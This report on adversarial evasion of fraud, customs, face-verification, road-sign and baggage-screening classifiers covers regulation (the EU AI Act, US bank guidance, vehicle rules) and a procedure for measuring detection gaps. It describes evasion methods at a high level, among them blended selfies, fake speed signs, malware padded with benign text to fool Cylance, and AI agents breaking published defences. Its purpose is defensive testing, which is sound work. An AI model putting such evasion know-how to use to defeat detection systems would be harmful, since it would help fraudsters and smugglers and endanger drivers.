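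Human review probably helps most when the reviewer has evidence the classifier didn't have. An analyst who compares an X-ray image with the weight of the wagon, or calls a customer about a payment, can catch an evasion that the classifier's inputs don't reveal. A reviewer who only rechecks those inputs may miss it for the same reason the classifier did.

Reviewers also need time to use that evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 untrained people either five or ten seconds to find a weapon in an X-ray image. Those with five seconds did worse, and an aid that was right 85% of the time lowered performance overall instead of making up for the shorter time. Real reviewers face similar pressure. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

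When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, reviewers should have more freedom to add alarms than to dismiss them. The airport results favour letting reviewers add alarms freely but not dismiss the machine's alarms on sight. Lithuanian analysts can currently overrule DIRVA in either direction. The system records what they do, so the service could open a random sample of the wagons that DIRVA flagged but analysts cleared, and find out how often the analysts were right.

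## What do organisations test today, and what do the rules require?

Organisations mostly test whether a classifier was accurate on past cases and whether it stays accurate in use. The rules for banks, cars and airports rarely require organisations to test what happens when someone tries to fool it. The EU's AI Act requires this, but most of the classifiers described so far fall outside the relevant article. For the others, the requirement starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

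### What practitioners have told researchers

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected machine-learning systems from attack (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*). Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The organisations worried most about poisoning attacks.

*Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 15 people who worked with machine learning. Many of them confused attacks on a model with ordinary computer security. That is a serious mistake for a bank, because strong passwords don't stop a customer from typing a false income into a form. The participants also tended to think about whole workflows, which is arguably better than studying single models, as academic researchers mostly do.

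Grosse and colleagues later ran two larger surveys. In the first, published in 2023, they questioned 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had been attacked or expected to become a target. In the second, published in 2024, they questioned 271 and found that researchers often assume attackers know more about a system than they usually could in practice. This is a good reason to include less knowledgeable attackers in a test, but it does not justify skipping the test.

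Awareness has probably improved since these studies. None of them shows how many fraud or customs classifiers were tested for evasion before going into service. The Bank of England's 2024 survey comes closest for finance, but it had no questions specifically about attacks. Nearly half of the firms surveyed only partly understood the AI they used. Such firms can still alter some inputs and watch how the scores change, but they will struggle to judge a supplier's claim that a model resists attack.

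### What US regulators advise banks

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the financial harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and most machine learning, so it applies to a typical fraud classifier but not to fraud rules that staff write by hand. The regulators describe several sound practices:

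- Developers test the model on data they didn't use to build it, and on data from a later period.
- Experts who are independent enough to be objective examine the model critically.
- The bank compares the model's outputs with what happened in reality.
- The bank monitors the model as products, customers, data and markets change.
- The bank validates models it buys in the same spirit, even if the supplier won't disclose the code.

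The guidance gives good advice, such as testing on later data to reveal drift, but it never mentions attackers. Comparing outputs with real outcomes will expose successful evasion only if the bank learns the outcomes, which it rarely does for money laundering. A money-laundering model could therefore pass every check on the list and still miss every transaction that criminals designed to evade it.

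A bank could treat an attack test as part of the critical examination, or as a way to find the model's limitations, but the guidance does not require it to. The regulators state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk, which could include neglecting a fraud model.

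The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. If a bank replaced its fraud classifier with a language model that read each application, the new model would fall outside the guidance. The regulators expect banks to control generative and agentic AI through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announces a request for information on how banks use AI, including these newer kinds. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

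### Other duties of banks

Bank security rules mostly protect computers, networks and data. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the most important banks must let specialists attack their live systems at least every three years. Those specialists typically try to break in. A fraudster who submits a carefully worded loan application doesn't break in, so a bank can do well in the exercise without learning whether its fraud scores are easy to manipulate. The bank could ask the specialists to try that too.

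Some regulators have warned about particular attacks. In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services sent firms a letter advising them to consider tests that check whether a live person is present, as protection against deepfakes. The department said the letter imposed no new requirements.

The EU's payment rules are more promising because they depend on how much fraud gets through. A payment company may skip extra customer authentication for an online card payment it judges low-risk, but only if its fraud rate is low enough. For payments of up to €100, fraud can make up at most 0.13% of the value of such transactions. The limit is 0.06% for payments of up to €250 and 0.01% for payments of up to €500. A company that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption.

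These limits apply to losses to real fraudsters, including those who deliberately evaded the classifier, so they come closer to measuring security than any accuracy test does. They work because most victims report the fraud. A similar limit for customs fraud or money laundering would be useless without another way of finding the missed cases, such as random inspection.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act asks for

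The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, is responsible for meeting these requirements.

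*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is the most detailed analysis. It explains that the Act uses "robustness" only for accidental problems, such as errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for deliberate attacks. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as adversarial examples and poisoning. A provider that tested a credit model only on noisy data would therefore have addressed just one of the two duties.

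Nolte and colleagues found several points that the Act leaves unclear:

- **Accuracy.** The Act doesn't define it, so providers can choose the measure.
- **Consistency.** The Act requires consistent performance but doesn't explain how to measure it or how much variation is acceptable.
- **The required level.** Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks.
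- **Model flaws.** Providers have to address these as well, but the term has no established technical meaning.

Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy under attack, but this measure can hide a much larger drop in detection. The classifier that screened a million customs declarations had an accuracy of 95%. If every smuggler learned to evade it, its detection rate would fall from 95% to zero, but its accuracy would fall only to 94.5%. A provider could report a drop of half a percentage point and call the classifier robust.

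Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty is slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers. That reading of the text is plausible, but it is awkward for a classifier meant to catch cheats, because the weaker duty covers the more important threat.

They also argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. Providers may also need to test the whole pipeline, because a component that is an improvement on its own can still weaken the system, as Gmail's file-type classifier did.

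Another difficulty is that Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses, but a loan applicant is authorised to fill in the lender's form. The mention of adversarial examples suggests that lawmakers meant to cover inputs of this kind, though a provider could dispute it.

### Which classifiers Article 15 leaves out

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate (Annex I of the Act) or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret Annex III. They are not law, and Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Under the draft's interpretation, Article 15 covers few of the systems discussed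 here.

| Classifier | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes, for essential services such as ordinary loans |
| Detection of financial fraud | No |
| Detection of money laundering | Not unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| One-to-one face match | No |
| Customs checks in administrative procedures | No |
| Road-sign recognition in cars | Not directly |
| Baggage screening at airports | Not directly |

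**Financial fraud.** Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. A classifier that only looks for stolen cards wouldn't fall under this entry even without the exception, because it doesn't assess anyone's credit. The exception matters for fraud checks on loan applications, such as software that spots forged identity documents or income statements. According to the European Commission, fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but the exception still applies if the lender later uses the result in a credit assessment.

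**Face verification.** Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement by searching a database. As reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), the entry excludes verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo on their passport chip is therefore not high-risk. If the gate also searched a criminal database for the face, the European Commission would treat it as remote identification.

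The Commission also excludes software that checks travel documents, including for morphs, from the separate entry on border control. Tests that check for a live person are generally high-risk at borders, but not when they only protect a one-to-one comparison. Article 15 therefore covers neither the kind of face check that failed at ABN AMRO nor the software that looks for morphs in passports.

The Act excludes verification because verification probably has little effect on people's fundamental rights compared with remote identification. That reasoning is fair to the person in front of the camera, who has agreed to the check, but it leaves out the people whose names impostors use to open accounts.

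**Customs.** Annex III covers five uses of AI in law enforcement: assessing who may become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating evidence, predicting offences and profiling people. The European Commission excludes systems that customs authorities use only for administrative procedures, such as import, export and transit. Its example is software that estimates whether goods break the rules on product safety or intellectual property. A system that customs also uses to detect crimes is high-risk only if it matches one of the five uses. A program that looks for hidden cigarettes in an X-ray of a lorry probably matches none of them, but a program that scores individual drivers on how likely they are to smuggle might match one.

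**Cars and baggage scanners.** Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists vehicle type-approval law and EU aviation security law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by these laws, and Article 15 isn't one of them. Since 27 July 2026, lawmakers have had to take Article 15's requirements into account when they write new technical rules for those sectors. Manufacturers will have no corresponding duty until the new rules exist.

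The European Commission states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list, so a lender can't avoid Article 15 just by having an employee approve each credit score. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring normally does.

### Later dates and late standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

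Standards matter because Article 15 gives no figures or test methods. A provider that follows an officially accepted standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by 30 April 2025. More than a year after that deadline, lawmakers were citing the delay as a reason to postpone the duties. Until the standards arrive, a bank and its supplier have to decide for themselves what counts as an "appropriate level" of resistance to attack.

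Many systems will stay exempt after the new dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Annex III duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its provider substantially modifies it after 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A provider that sells one copy of a credit-scoring system before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. Lenders often retrain such models, and the regulation doesn't specify whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change of design.

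The 2026 regulation also clarifies that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. The rule avoids duplicate paperwork, but it may or may not protect against evasion, depending on how carefully manufacturers and inspectors check the cybersecurity part of the declaration.

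### Rules for cars

Since July 2024, manufacturers have needed approval under UN Regulation No. 155 for every new car they sell in the EU. They have to assess the risk of cyberattack, protect the car and test the protections. The regulation's list of threats includes compromised servers, malicious software updates and false radio messages, but not misleading road signs. Manufacturers also have to consider any other relevant risk, which could include a poster that the car misreads as a speed limit sign.

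The EU sets a separate performance test for the speed-limit assistance that all new cars must have. During a drive on public roads, the system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. This measures accuracy in ordinary traffic. A car could pass and still accept every fake sign that Ma and colleagues designed, because the test route is unlikely to contain any.

The United States does not require cars to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA's voluntary *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and attempts to trigger false detections by machine-learning systems. It describes the threat better than the binding UN regulation does.

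A system that reads road signs may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that only assists the user is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that displays the speed limit might qualify for this exclusion, but one that controls the car's speed probably wouldn't.

### Rules for baggage screening

EU airports may use only screening equipment that meets official detection standards, most of which are secret. Since the end of 2021, airports and airlines have also had to identify their critical computer systems and protect them from cyberattacks. This requirement should make it harder to tamper with a scanner's software, but it does not address the metal objects that Liu and colleagues put in suitcases, because a passenger can pack one without touching the software.

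The 2026 regulation also amended EU aviation safety law, which covers aircraft, aerodromes and air traffic control. The amendment requires future rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's requirements into account. Baggage security checks come under a different law, which the AI Act had already amended in a similar way.

EU countries have to run covert tests of aviation security, in which inspectors try to get prohibited items through a checkpoint without warning the staff. Banks and customs services would do well to copy this requirement. Each test covers the scanner, the software, the screeners and the procedures together. In similar US tests in 2015, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Tests with ordinary prohibited items don't show whether someone could fool the software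 on purpose, but it would be easy to add items designed for that.

### Should the rules ask for more?

One argument for light rules is the burden of compliance. EU lawmakers concluded that this burden had become heavier than they expected, largely because companies had to prepare without standards. The US regulators argue that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another. Attacks also change quickly, so a fixed list of tests could soon be out of date. A weak mandatory test can also do harm, because a lender that passes it may stop looking for problems. The filtered test in FraudBench, for example, made a very vulnerable loan model look safe.

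Organisations may also have enough reason to test without a rule requiring it. A bank that has to refund customers loses money whenever its classifier misses a stolen card. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse most victims tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Under this kind of liability, a company pays for failures but can choose how to test its classifier.

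This argument is persuasive for card fraud but much weaker where someone else bears the loss. When criminals launder money through an account they opened with a fake selfie, most of the harm falls on the people they defrauded. A customs service doesn't lose its own money when it clears an undervalued shipment. A driver who brakes for a fake speed limit may cause a crash that costs the manufacturer nothing. In these cases the organisation has less reason to look for weaknesses, so a legal duty would add more.

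Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular attacks, but regulators could still require an organisation to test its classifier against attackers with realistic aims and resources, and to report which attacks it tried and the detection rate under each. They could receive the results in confidence, as they already do for airport scanners. A small lender would still need help with the cost, perhaps through shared tests of products that many lenders buy.

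Lawmakers also justify exclusions by pointing to other laws that already cover the same products. This reasoning works for many risks but is much weaker for evasion, which those laws do little to cover. The AI Act leaves cars to type-approval law, which requires tests of speed-limit recognition on ordinary roads. The Act also exempts fraud detection, but bank security rules concentrate on break-ins.

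## How should an organisation measure the gap before it relies on a classifier?

An organisation should measure how many attacks the classifier detects when attackers adapt to it, then work out what the misses would cost. Accuracy can't show this. In the example below, missed attacks more than triple while accuracy falls by about a twentieth of a percentage point. The law rarely requires such a test, so most organisations have to design their own. A sensible procedure has eight steps:

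1. Name the decision that the classifier will make or influence, and put a cost on each kind of error.
2. Write a threat model for each likely attacker, including what they can spend.
3. List everything those attackers can change, and what each change costs them.
4. Test the classifier with adaptive attacks that stay within those limits.
5. Test the whole system, including staff and later checks.
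6. Set limits on what the classifier may decide.
7. Monitor it in use, including the cases it clears.
8. Rehearse what staff will do if they have to switch it off.

The organisation needs to write its threat model before it runs the tests, because a team that writes it afterwards may be tempted to leave out the attacks that worked.

### Costs, attackers and inputs

Suppose a bank receives 2,000,000 online account applications a year, 10,000 of them from fraudsters. A classifier clears most applications immediately and flags the rest for staff. The bank estimates that each fraudulent account it opens does €2,000 of damage, and that each false alarm costs €20 in staff time and lost customers. The €2,000 estimate should include losses to people outside the bank, such as fraud victims whose money passes through the account.

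The threat model should be specific enough for a tester to follow. The bank might describe a group that buys stolen identity documents and ready-made face-swapping software, can spend €500 on each account, makes 20 attempts a week, and learns only whether the bank accepted each application. A second attacker might be a former employee of the supplier who knows how the classifier works. The Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of fraud methods from the US research organisation MITRE, can help the bank write these descriptions. According to MITRE's *Blog Posts*, it gives fraud and security staff a shared way to describe what fraudsters do.

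The bank then lists the classifier's inputs and who controls them.

| Input | Who controls it | Cost to a fraudster of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income and occupation | The applicant | Almost nothing |
| Selfie and photo of the document | The applicant | Low, with ready-made software |
| Phone and internet connection | The applicant | Low to moderate |
| Credit record | The credit bureau | High, though a fraudster can steal the identity of someone with a good record |
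| Signed data on a passport chip | The state | Very high without the genuine passport |

The bank can use this list to run a cheap first test before hiring any specialists. It takes known frauds, replaces the values in the first row with ones typical of honest applicants, and counts how many the classifier still flags. If the detection rate falls sharply, the classifier depends heavily on those values to detect fraud.

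### Testing with adaptive attacks

The specialists should know how the classifier and its defences work, even if most fraudsters don't. Otherwise they will spend much of their time guessing what a determined attacker might eventually find out. After the first test, they can repeat it with only the information available to an outsider. They should count a case as missed if any permitted attempt gets it past the classifier.

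Suppose the classifier detected 95% of frauds in ordinary testing, but only 40% of the cases that the specialists adapted (160 of 400). Chance alone makes the second figure uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. The specialists' skill is a larger source of uncertainty. A better team might have got more cases past the classifier, so 40% is probably too optimistic.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is secure. The attack may have been badly designed, as in FraudBench's filtered test, where most of the altered loan records were invalid. It may also have failed because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to attackers but leaves the classifier just as easy to fool by other means.

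Several checks can expose a weak attack. The attack should work on an undefended version of the same classifier. It should succeed more often as the testers allow larger changes to the input, and nearly always when they set no limit. A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one.

### Fixed suites and averages

Many testers run a standard suite of attacks, which needs few resources and makes results comparable. Talluri (2026) argues in *AUTO-ART* that such suites go out of date and that their average scores hide the worst cases. The history of AutoAttack, the suite behind RobustBench, supports the first point. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 and used it to retest more than 50 defended models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than previously reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Guo and colleagues later designed an attack that did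 better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Sometimes a whole type of defence fails when it is tested better. One type uses an image generator to clean each picture before it is classified. Talluri cites work by Kassis and colleagues, who found that the apparent robustness of this defence collapsed when they calculated the gradients correctly and allowed for the generator's randomness.

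To test the second point, Talluri took ten robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. Their usual scores come from attacks that may change every pixel slightly. He added attacks that limit the change in other ways, including one that can concentrate it in a few pixels. Robust accuracy averaged over the different kinds of attack was 12.3 points lower than the usual score. Under the most effective kind it was 23.5 points lower, which is 11.2 points below the average. (The abstract wrongly gives 23.5 points as the difference between the average and the worst case.) The gaps depend partly on how large a change he allowed for each kind of attack, and all ten classifiers work on small photographs, but scores from one kind of attack should overstate worst-case robustness on other data too.

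An average across classes can also hide a weak class. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated a separate robustness score for each class in 22 robust image classifiers. The score is a guaranteed lower limit on how much an attacker must change an image, averaged over the class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, and "dog" in the other four. In the CIFAR-10 classifier with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, cats scored 0.283 and automobiles 0.616. Two of the five ImageNet classifiers had a class whose score rounded to zero.

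Shah and colleagues also report that more robust classifiers tend to treat classes less equally, which is true of the difference between the best and worst class. That difference naturally grows when all the scores are higher. By their relative measure, a version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes, the more robust classifiers were mostly more equal. This evidence gives organisations reason to ask for results by class, but no good reason to avoid robust classifiers.

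Suppose 9,500 of the bank's 10,000 frauds are of familiar types and 500 use blended selfies. If the classifier detects 98% of the familiar types and 38% of the blended selfies, its overall detection rate is still 95%. A fraudster who learns about this weakness will use blended selfies, and the 95% rate will then no longer apply to the attacks the bank receives.

### Testing the whole system

A separate test should send cases through the real channel without warning the staff who handle them. The results can differ greatly from those of testing the classifier alone, as they did for road signs and commercial cars. The bank's management should authorise the test in advance and use its own or consenting people's identities.

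The testers should record where each attempt stopped, how long the bank took to notice the ones that got through, and how much money a fraudster could have moved by then. Unlike results from testing the classifier alone, these will include accounts that a later check stopped and applications that staff approved despite a flag.

### What the gap costs

The bank now has two detection rates, but neither applies to all fraudsters. Some will adapt to the classifier and others will keep using old methods. If *s* is the share who adapt, the expected yearly loss is:

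loss = *N* · [ (1 − *s*)·(1 − *d*) + *s*·(1 − *dₐ*) ] · *c* + *F* · *k*

Here *N* is the number of attacks, *d* the ordinary detection rate, *dₐ* the detection rate against attackers who adapt, *c* the cost of a missed attack, *F* the number of false alarms and *k* the cost of each. In this example, *N* = 10,000, *d* = 95%, *dₐ* = 40% and *c* = €2,000. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest applications, false alarms cost €398,000 a year whatever the fraudsters do.

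| Share who adapt | Missed attacks | Detection rate | Accuracy | Loss from missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 95.0% | 98.980% | €1.0 million |
| 5% | 775 | 92.3% | 98.966% | €1.6 million |
| 20% | 1,600 | 84.0% | 98.925% | €3.2 million |
| 50% | 3,250 | 67.5% | 98.843% | €6.5 million |
| 100% | 6,000 | 40.0% | 98.705% | €12.0 million |

If a fifth of the fraudsters adapt, misses rise from 500 to 1,600. Accuracy falls by only 0.055 percentage points, because there are only 1,100 extra errors among 2,000,000 cases. Each percentage point of fraudsters who adapt adds 55 misses and €110,000 in losses.

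No laboratory test can measure *s*, because it depends on what fraudsters choose to do. The bank should therefore decide how much it can afford to lose, then calculate how many fraudsters would have to adapt to cause that loss. If it can afford to lose €4 million a year to missed attacks, it can tolerate 2,000 of them, which it would reach if about 27% of fraudsters adapted. Managers would find it much easier to discuss whether that is likely than whether an accuracy of 98.9% is good enough.

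The table could easily be too optimistic, because it is based on the assumptions that an adaptive fraudster does no more damage per account than a careless one and that the number of attacks stays at 10,000. If each missed account belonging to an adaptive fraudster cost €10,000, the loss at *s* = 20% would be €12.8 million instead of €3.2 million. An evasion method that works would also attract more fraudsters, which would increase the number of attacks.

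AI may also make it easier for attackers to adapt. In 2025 Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break published defences without human help. According to Talluri, the agents succeeded against only 13% to 21% of defences in researchers' real code, though they did much better on simplified exercises. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the bank shouldn't assume *s* will stay the same.

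### Estimating what slips through

Once the classifier is in use, the bank can inspect a random sample of the applications it cleared. Suppose staff investigate 3,000 of them thoroughly and find no fraud. If the true share of fraud among cleared applications were *r*, the chance of this would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

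*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases inspected. The classifier clears about 1.97 million applications a year, so the bank can be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 1,970 frauds. In the example, that means at most 27% of the fraudsters adapted, which would keep the loss just within what the bank can bear.

Finding no fraud in a sample of 3,000 is weak reassurance, because it would happen about 47% of the time if the bank had missed 500 frauds and about 9% of the time if it had missed 1,600. To distinguish these cases reliably, the bank would have to inspect about 30,000 applications, where it would expect to find about 8 frauds if it had missed 500 and 24 if it had missed 1,600. If it spread the 3,000 inspections evenly over ten types of application, finding no fraud in a type would only limit that type's rate of missed fraud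 to about 1%.

Finding a few frauds also leaves the total uncertain. Three in 3,000 cases would give an estimate of about 1,970 misses, but the true total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 400 to 5,800. All these figures assume that inspection always detects fraud. If it detects only 60% of frauds, finding none in 3,000 cases puts the upper limit at 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

Even a very large sample describes only the fraudsters who had already applied. The calculation works because the staff draw cases at random from that year's applications, but they can't draw from next year's. Ordinary applicants usually change slowly, so last year's are a fair guide to next year's. A fraudster who discovers a weakness, however, may change methods overnight and tell others, so the bank has to keep sampling. The formula also doesn't apply to the specialists' attacks, because those aren't a random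 sample of what fraudsters will try. Even if 3,000 attempts by specialists all fail, future attackers could still succeed often.

An organisation can supplement random inspection with other sources. Suppose victims' complaints expose 200 fraudulent accounts that the classifier had cleared, and reports from other banks expose 150, with 30 accounts on both lists. Complaints exposed 30 of the 150 accounts that other banks reported, which is a fifth. If the lists are independent, the 200 accounts exposed by complaints are also about a fifth of all missed accounts, so the classifier missed about 1,000. The real total is probably higher, because the most conspicuous accounts tend to appear on both lists.

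### Limits, monitoring and a fallback

The cheapest way to reduce the loss may be to limit the damage a wrongly cleared case can cause. Suppose the bank restricts transfers from new accounts for the first month, which cuts the damage per fraudulent account from €2,000 to €500. At *s* = 20%, the loss from missed attacks falls from €3.2 million to €0.8 million, although the classifier misses just as many. The limit will annoy some honest customers, and the bank should include that cost. It should also write down which decisions the classifier may not make, such as approving business accounts if the tests didn't cover them.

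Monitoring is difficult because outcomes arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Until then, a bank can watch for changes in the inputs, the scores and the classifier's confidence. Solozobov tested four such signals on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. The signals changed when he altered the borrowers' details, but none changed when he altered only which loans defaulted.

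The second result was inevitable because the signals don't use the outcomes, but the danger it describes is real. If fraudsters learn to submit applications that look exactly like honest ones, the inputs and scores may hardly change while fraud rises. Even at *s* = 20%, adaptive fraudsters send only one application in a thousand, too few to shift most averages noticeably. This kind of monitoring is useful for detecting accidents and large changes in the customer base, but it can't replace random inspection.

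It can also produce many useless alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every statistical test for a change in the data was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. The bank should therefore agree in advance how to respond to each level of alarm. Solozobov proposes responses ranging from more manual review, through stricter rules and committee review, to returning to the previous version.

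The bank also has to know that its fallback works. In the example, the classifier flags about 80 applications a day, and staff can presumably handle that many. Without the classifier, they would face almost 5,500 a day and could check about 1.5% of them, so a plan to review every application manually would fail on the first day. The bank could instead use an older model, apply a few simple rules, or delay accounts until applicants visit a branch. It should try the chosen plan for a day and measure the backlog as well as the fraud.

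How quickly an organisation can approve a new model also affects its losses. At the Luxembourg bank that Simonetto studied, a new model took 28 days to pass its checks. If a successful method spread and *s* rose from 20% to 100%, the invented bank would lose about €24,000 more a day, or about €675,000 over 28 days.

### Robust models or ordinary security?

If the tests reveal a large gap, the bank could buy a more robust classifier, or keep the one it has and rely on it less. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should do the latter, because attacks on their models are rare, robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and robust models are usually less accurate. Ordinary measures, such as requiring a verified payment card, adding rules written by people or retraining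 the model every quarter, often reduce the risk more cheaply.

They support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of all cases that are attacks, and *R* the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other cases. It leaves out the cost of training. The robust model is then worthwhile if it loses less accuracy than

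*z* = *p·A·R* / (1 − *p* + *p·R*)

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of cases are attacks and all errors cost the same (*R* = 1). The robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so it needs an accuracy above 94.05%. Few robust image classifiers come that close to ordinary ones in accuracy. The assumptions also favour the robust model, since real robust models still fail against many attacks.

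However, the conclusion depends heavily on *R*. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit on the robust model's loss is 8.7 points. In the bank's case, adaptive attacks make up 0.1% of applications at *s* = 20%, and a missed fraud costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If all ordinary errors were false alarms, the limit would be about 9 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves the loaned money to a country that won't help to recover it.

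They also examined eight published cases and judged that measures outside the model would have been enough in most of them. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. They judged that in-person registration, with a cryptographic key for signing invoices, would have been a better remedy than a robust face matcher because it would have made the stolen photographs much less useful. These judgements are reasonable, but nobody tested the proposed remedies, and eight cases are too few to represent most companies.

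Researchers studied the antivirus program Cylance to find out which files it classified as safe. When they added text from those files to malware, the program classified the malware as safe too. Anyone could buy a copy and study it, so Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to a more robust model. There are also few alternatives after a data breach has exposed a model's details, and probably for models used in cars.

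Raff and colleagues say three kinds of organisation should take robustness more seriously: governments, which may face hostile states; banks, because successful attacks pay well; and companies whose models become part of other organisations' products. Most of the organisations discussed here belong to one of these groups. A customs service is part of a government, and the makers of baggage scanners supply software that many airports depend on. The paper's title is good advice for a shop that sorts its customer emails, but much weaker advice for a bank's fraud department.

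Timing also matters, because fooling the classifier may become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves and other routes become harder. Raff and colleagues make this point themselves and want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

Suppose the invented bank is considering a hardened classifier that detects 70% of adaptive attacks instead of 40%, but detects only 93% of ordinary attacks and wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of honest applications. If each missed fraud costs €2,000, the classifier pays for itself when more than about 9% of fraudsters adapt. If the bank first limits transfers from new accounts, so that a missed fraud costs €500, the break-even point rises to about 19%. The transfer limit is therefore the better first step, and it reduces the loss from a missed fraud whatever the reason for the miss. The hardened classifier may still be worth buying later,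 especially if random inspection suggests that many fraudsters have adapted.

### What the voluntary frameworks add

Four recent frameworks can help with parts of the procedure, though none of them can measure a particular classifier.

The NIST taxonomy is a useful checklist for the threat model, because its categories include the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues meant it to provide a common language for later standards and practical guides, so it doesn't include a test that a bank could run.

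MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques, countermeasures and case studies. It has grown from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 in a version that Talluri describes. Each technique has a maturity level, which helps a bank to separate methods that criminals use from those marked "feasible", which only researchers have shown to work. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and other banks contributed to it. Much of the recent work concerns language models and agents. For example, the first exercises for imitating attackers were about chatbots, so a fraud team will have to adapt them.

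The newest of the four is ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, gives its publication date as 14 October 2026 and its aim as informing organisations of any kind. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats, including evasion. The standard devotes about a page to each, covering consequences, detection and mitigation. According to the commentary, it largely omits accidents and dishonest employees. A bank could use the standard to brief managers, but a tester would need more than a page on evasion.

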